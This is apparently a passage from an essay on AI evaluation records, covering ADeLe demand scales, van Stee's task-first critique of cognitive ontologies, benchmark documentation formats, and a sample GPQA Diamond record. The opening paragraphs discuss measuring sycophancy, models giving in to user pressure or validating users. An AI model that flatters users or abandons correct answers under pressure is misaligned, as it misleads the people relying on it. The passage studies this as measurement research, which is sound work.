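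Burnell and colleagues limited their ten faculties to capabilities. They consider propensities critical for deployment decisions, but left a full account of them outside the scope of their paper. The ADeLe team hopes to extend its demand levels to propensities such as deception. They would rate features of a situation that might bring out the behaviour, such as high stakes or conflicting goals, instead of how much reasoning a question requires. They could then train a model to predict how an AI system will behave in a new situation.

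For sycophancy, one could rate how much pressure the user applies and fit an S-shaped curve to how often the model gives in. ADeLe uses similar curves for abilities, but this one would rise with pressure. *θ* would be the pressure at which the model gives in half the time. With *θ* = 3 and a steepness of 1, the model would give in 12% of the time at level 1, 50% at level 3 and 73% at level 4.

SycEval already has a rough scale of this kind. Its objections escalate from "you are wrong" to a claim of expertise, then an invented justification and finally a fake citation. But in the late objections, the user names an answer only from the third level on. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer at every level, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose by nearly 50 points at the first two levels and by only a few points at the other two. A curve fitted to the original objections would have jumped at level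 3, and an evaluator would have attributed the jump to the invented justification, when it came mostly from naming an answer.

The forecasts that support ADeLe predicted whether models would answer questions correctly, so they are not evidence that a scale of pressure would work. A good test would be to fit the curve on one kind of sycophancy and use it to predict another. The results from Yang and colleagues are discouraging, because in all three of their models, the training that made the model hold on to right answers more often also made it validate users more in personal conflicts. A single *θ* could not describe both changes, so evaluators would need at least one scale for factual pressure and another for social pressure.

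## Should an evaluation record begin with the task or with the ability?

An evaluation record should begin with the task, because evaluators can usually agree on what they asked a model to do even when they disagree about what its answers measure. The record still needs ability labels so that people can search it by ability, but each label should be a separate claim with a name and evidence attached. Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over the same choice for cognitive ontologies.

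### The case against starting with concepts

The Cognitive Atlas starts with concepts and lets people split, or "fork", any whose definition they dispute. The philosopher Annemarie van Stee (2025), in *Apples and oranges*, objects that forking only shows that a disagreement exists and doesn't help anyone decide which studies to compare.

Van Stee would build an ontology from the stimuli, instructions, required responses and control conditions of tasks. Researchers can look up which words appeared on the screen, even though they may never agree on what working memory is. She follows Carrie Figdor, who wrote in 2011 that a useful cognitive ontology "depends essentially on a useful task ontology". Van Stee adds that the name of a task is not detailed enough, because researchers can form different contrasts within one task, as with the Sternberg task.

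She illustrates the problem with the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule that changes along the way. Some researchers publish their results under "working memory" and others under "task switching", even when they use the same contrast. Pooling studies by label therefore separates experiments that belong together.

### Conceptual review

Van Stee calls her method conceptual review. It has three phases, which she demonstrates on brain-imaging studies of self-reflection.

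In the first phase, the reviewer records each study's label, stimuli, timing, instructions and control condition. Most of the self-reflection studies showed people personality adjectives, such as "ambitious" or "careless", and gave them two to four seconds to judge whether each word described them. Four studies used no stimuli and asked people to think freely about who they were for 9.9 to 120 seconds. Researchers had used at least ten labels for these two kinds of task, and had applied "self-reflection" to both.

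In the second phase, the reviewer compares the methods and traces their history to find the assumptions behind each one. The adjective task came from memory research, where psychologists had found that people remember adjectives better after judging whether the words describe them than after counting syllables. The task's two-second limit suits a memory experiment but leaves little time to reflect. The adjectives themselves go back to two psychologists who went through a 1925 dictionary and noted 17,953 words that could describe a personality. A later researcher took a selection from their lists and left out physical traits, keeping "strong-minded" but not "strong". Anyone who uses his list therefore assumes, probably without knowing it, that personality belongs to the mind and not the body.

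In the third phase, the reviewer decides which studies are comparable and which are valid. Van Stee argues that people in the adjective task quickly retrieve an existing rough picture of themselves, whereas people in the free task can build a new one. One participant in a free-reflection study said they were talkative but had sides that only friends knew about, which nobody could express by answering yes or no to "extroverted". Van Stee proposes calling the adjective task "accessing one's personality schema" and the free task "self-reflection on personality".

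She also rejects some control conditions. In several studies, people judged whether an adjective was in capital letters, and the researchers subtracted that brain activity from the activity during self-judgement. The remaining activity could come from thinking about any person. Judgements about Einstein or the queen are a better control, but people know themselves much better than Einstein, so familiarity could explain the difference.

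The choice of label has practical consequences. Researchers have used the adjective task to study patients with schizophrenia, who are thought to have trouble with self-reflection. If van Stee is right, they measured how those patients retrieve a self-image from memory rather than how they self-reflect. Earlier reviewers of this literature missed the distinction, although some were specifically interested in the literature's concepts.

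### What task details leave open

The best reply to van Stee is that a list of task details isn't enough to determine which studies belong together. The adjective studies also differ from one another: some allowed two seconds and others four, and the comparison person might be a president, a friend or the participant's mother. Van Stee ignores most of these differences when she groups the studies, but treats the difference between adjectives and free reflection as decisive. Her stated criterion is that studies belong together if their methods induce the same mental processes, so her grouping depends on what she thinks happens in people's minds and therefore relies on the disputed concepts.

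They even affect the inventory. Nobody can write down every detail of an experiment, and van Stee tells reviewers to include whatever influences the concept under study. A reviewer who didn't think familiarity mattered might not record whom participants compared themselves with.

She concedes much of this. She writes that choosing a label is "a matter of analysis and argument", and that the hard question is when two tasks are comparable *enough*. But she responds that reviewers who disagree can at least argue from the same recorded facts.

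I find that defence persuasive, because labels are easier to replace than task details. If a later researcher decided that four seconds is long enough for reflection but two seconds is not, they could use van Stee's inventory to regroup the studies in an afternoon. They would have to reread every paper if the database stored only the label "self-reflection".

Test scores can settle part of the dispute. People's scores on the N-back test correlate weakly, or not at all, with their scores on tests in which they repeat lists of words or digits. That is a good reason not to treat the tests as interchangeable, but it doesn't show which of them should be called a test of "working memory".

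### Describing tasks and running them

The Cognitive Paradigm Ontology describes tasks, with separate fields for the kind of stimulus (visual or auditory, for example), the particular stimulus (such as faces or words), the response and the instructions. Its designers derived it from BrainMap, a database of brain-imaging studies. Hastings and colleagues explain that these descriptions let researchers group experiments by objective similarities, whether the experimenters meant to study memory, attention or something else.

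The fields are broad, as Varoquaux and colleagues noted when they used them to combine 30 studies, but they work better than one might expect for van Stee's example. The free-reflection studies have no stimulus, so the stimulus field alone would separate them from the adjective studies. But judging whether "stubborn" describes you and judging whether it is in capital letters have the same stimulus and could have the same response. Only the instructions distinguish these two tasks, so someone has to record them precisely.

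The designers of the Atlas intended to link it to this ontology. Van Stee reports that the Atlas is now "a quiet place to visit" and that the task ontology is "entirely asleep". Researchers gain little by entering data. She hopes conceptual reviewers will enter it, since they could publish their analyses and would want people to find them.

*The Experiment Factory* connected tasks to concepts in a more practical way. It has over 80 tasks and surveys, each stored in a folder with the code that runs it in a web browser and a short configuration file:

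| Field | If a developer leaves it out |
|---|---|
| files that run the task | the task is invalid |
| unique identifier | the task is invalid |
| running time | the task is invalid |
| software library | the task is invalid |
| whether the task is ready for use | the task is invalid |
| Cognitive Atlas concept | the developer gets a warning |
| reference to the literature | the developer gets a warning |
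| names of contributors | nothing happens |

This record is task-first because a developer must supply a working task but doesn't have to name a concept. An automated browser goes through each new or modified experiment to confirm that it runs, but no program can confirm that the experiment measures a concept such as "response inhibition".

The concept field has two weaknesses that AI evaluators should avoid. It applies to the whole experiment rather than to a contrast within it, and it has no place to record who chose the concept or why. The designers also recommend that developers start by copying a similar experiment and modifying it, but a concept copied along with the code may not fit the new experiment.

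### What AI evaluation records contain now

AI researchers have proposed several formats for documenting evaluations. They describe different things, so an evaluator might reasonably use more than one.

In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) designed a card that describes a benchmark independently of the models tested on it. The card's fields include the goal, tasks, data, metrics, limitations and targeted risks. There is no separate field for the construct, so readers have to infer the construct from the goal. For example, the card for BBQ gives the goal as measuring social biases in question answering. A critic who thinks BBQ mostly measures reasoning could mention this under "limitations", but couldn't enter "reasoning" as a rival label for the construct.

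*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a 27-item questionnaire from Meta. One field, "Principles Tested", comes close to recording the construct. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the answer is "Algorithmic problem-solving; Language-specific syntax; Edge case handling". Another field records how the designers validated the measurement. But the answers are free text, so a search for one wording would miss answers that use another.

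*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared results format from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. Each record covers one run of one model and has no field for the construct. Contributors could store ability labels in an open-ended section for extra information, but they have no standard way to do it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), from the same coalition, combines these run records with automatically generated benchmark cards. Its reporting framework includes "tested constructs" among the items to report, but the benchmark cards give these only in free-text fields such as the goal. Each benchmark also has one or more tags from a list of 18 categories.

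| Format | Describes | Required | Where the construct goes | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | a benchmark | whatever applies; the automated version requires most fields | goal and tasks | 211 automated cards matched to benchmarks in Evaluation Cards |
| Eval Factsheets | an evaluation method | mainly what others need to reproduce it | "Principles Tested" | three worked examples in the paper |
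| Every Eval Ever | one run of a model | model, source, test software, dataset, metric and score | no field | over 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks |
| Evaluation Cards | results joined to benchmark descriptions | nothing | free text and category tags | about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks |

Laboratories haven't necessarily adopted these formats, despite the large numbers. About 71% of the runs in the *Every Eval Ever* collection came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Volunteers also wrote programs that convert public leaderboards into the format. Government requirements could encourage more direct use. Batzner and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments and that current reporting doesn't support them. Reuel and colleagues say they are in contact with the US and UK government AI institutes.

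Van Stee's argument assumes that the task details are available, but in AI evaluation they usually aren't. Reuel and colleagues looked for two settings that someone would need to repeat a test: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of its output. At least one was missing from 96.5% of results. When developers and outsiders both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the developers' reports included none of the settings checked, and the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

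Missing details make large disagreements hard to explain. Reuel and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro scores for 172 models that had results from at least two sources, and found that the sources differed by more than five points for 82 of them. One model, QwQ-32B, had 76.4% on one leaderboard and 12.0% on another. Batzner and colleagues describe an older case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because evaluators had used different harnesses, the software and instructions used to test a model. The *Every Eval Ever* collection keeps both results, and its maintainers don't try to decide which of two valid runs is correct.

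Even a full set of instructions may not identify the task. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from the HELM project and compared individual answers with HELM's records. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different questions because the data-processing software had ordered the rows differently. On another, HELM's records for the model Pythia contained blank answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced text. A record should therefore identify the exact questions and keep the answers. The format supports this with an optional file of individual responses and a code computed from each question and its reference answer.

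### A record for GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be very hard even for people who can search the web. The facts below come mostly from a real run that Reuel and colleagues use as an example.

| Task fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond, multiple choice |
| Number of questions | 198 |
| Copy of the questions | the "reasoningMIA" copy on Hugging Face, "train" split |
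| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI |
| Software serving the model | SGLang |
| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Evaluator | Writer, Inc., independent of the developer |
| Date of the run | 18 April 2026 |
| Prompt, temperature and maximum output | not given |
| Scoring rule | share of right answers, from 0 to 1 |
| Score | 0.843, or 167 of 198 |

The benchmark card for this result describes all 448 GPQA questions, but the exact score, 0.84343…, equals 167 ÷ 198, which fits the 198 questions in the Diamond subset. With 198 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89%. The copy of the questions isn't the designers' own, so a careful evaluator would check that it matches the original.

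The ability labels follow in a separate table. Only the first row is real, and the others are invented to show how rival labels could appear side by side.

| Ability label | Taxonomy and version | Annotator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning | Evaluation Cards' 18 categories, 2026 | Reuel and colleagues | category tag for filtering benchmarks |
| knowledge of natural sciences, level 4 | ADeLe 1.0 | a language model | average rating over all 198 questions |
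| logical reasoning, level 3 | ADeLe 1.0 | the same language model | average rating over all 198 questions |
| general knowledge | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, 2025 | two chemists | read 50 questions and agreed on 44 |

The record should include the taxonomy's version because a label's meaning can change. Once ADeLe's designers extend their scales, for example, a "5" from version 1.0 could become an 8. The record should also identify the annotator and the evidence for each label, so that readers can give more weight to a label based on every question than to one based on the benchmark's title.

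Parts of this design already exist. The automated benchmark cards can store a source and evidence for each field and name the taxonomy a risk comes from. Reuel and colleagues store their category tags separately from the original card, so readers can distinguish the designers' description from someone else's classification. Extending this to abilities would mostly require agreeing on a few more fields.

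Van Stee could object that rival labels, like forked concepts, only display a disagreement. That is partly true, and someone who wants a simple list of reasoning benchmarks will still have to choose whose labels to use. But the people who disagree are all describing the same 198 questions, and each has to give a reason. If a label turns out to be wrong, an evaluator can withdraw it without changing the task facts or the score.

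### One query that works and one that doesn't

Suppose someone wants to average models' scores on "reasoning" benchmarks and would like to know which ones to inspect first. A database of such records could answer this query:

```
find results
where  evaluator is independent of the developer
  and  Evaluation Cards 2026 label = "reasoning"
  and  another annotator's label = "general knowledge"
```

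The result for Kimi K2 Thinking would appear in the list with all four labels. The person could then read some of the questions, or leave GPQA Diamond out and see whether the average changes much. Without the separate labels, GPQA Diamond would look like an undisputed test of reasoning.

The same record can't show whether Kimi K2 Thinking is better at reasoning than at recalling facts. The model got 31 questions wrong. It may have lacked a fact each time, or known the facts and drawn the wrong conclusion. All four labels apply to the same score, so adding a fifth wouldn't help.

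To tell whether a model's mistakes come from missing knowledge or weak reasoning, an evaluator would need a comparison, such as a second run on the same questions with the relevant facts supplied in the prompt. If the model's score rose from 167 to 190, most of its mistakes probably came from missing knowledge. If it rose only to 170, reasoning would be the more likely problem. The evaluator would record the second run's task facts separately and attach the "knowledge" label to the difference between the two scores. That difference still wouldn't isolate knowledge perfectly, because a list of relevant facts also hints at how to solve the problem.
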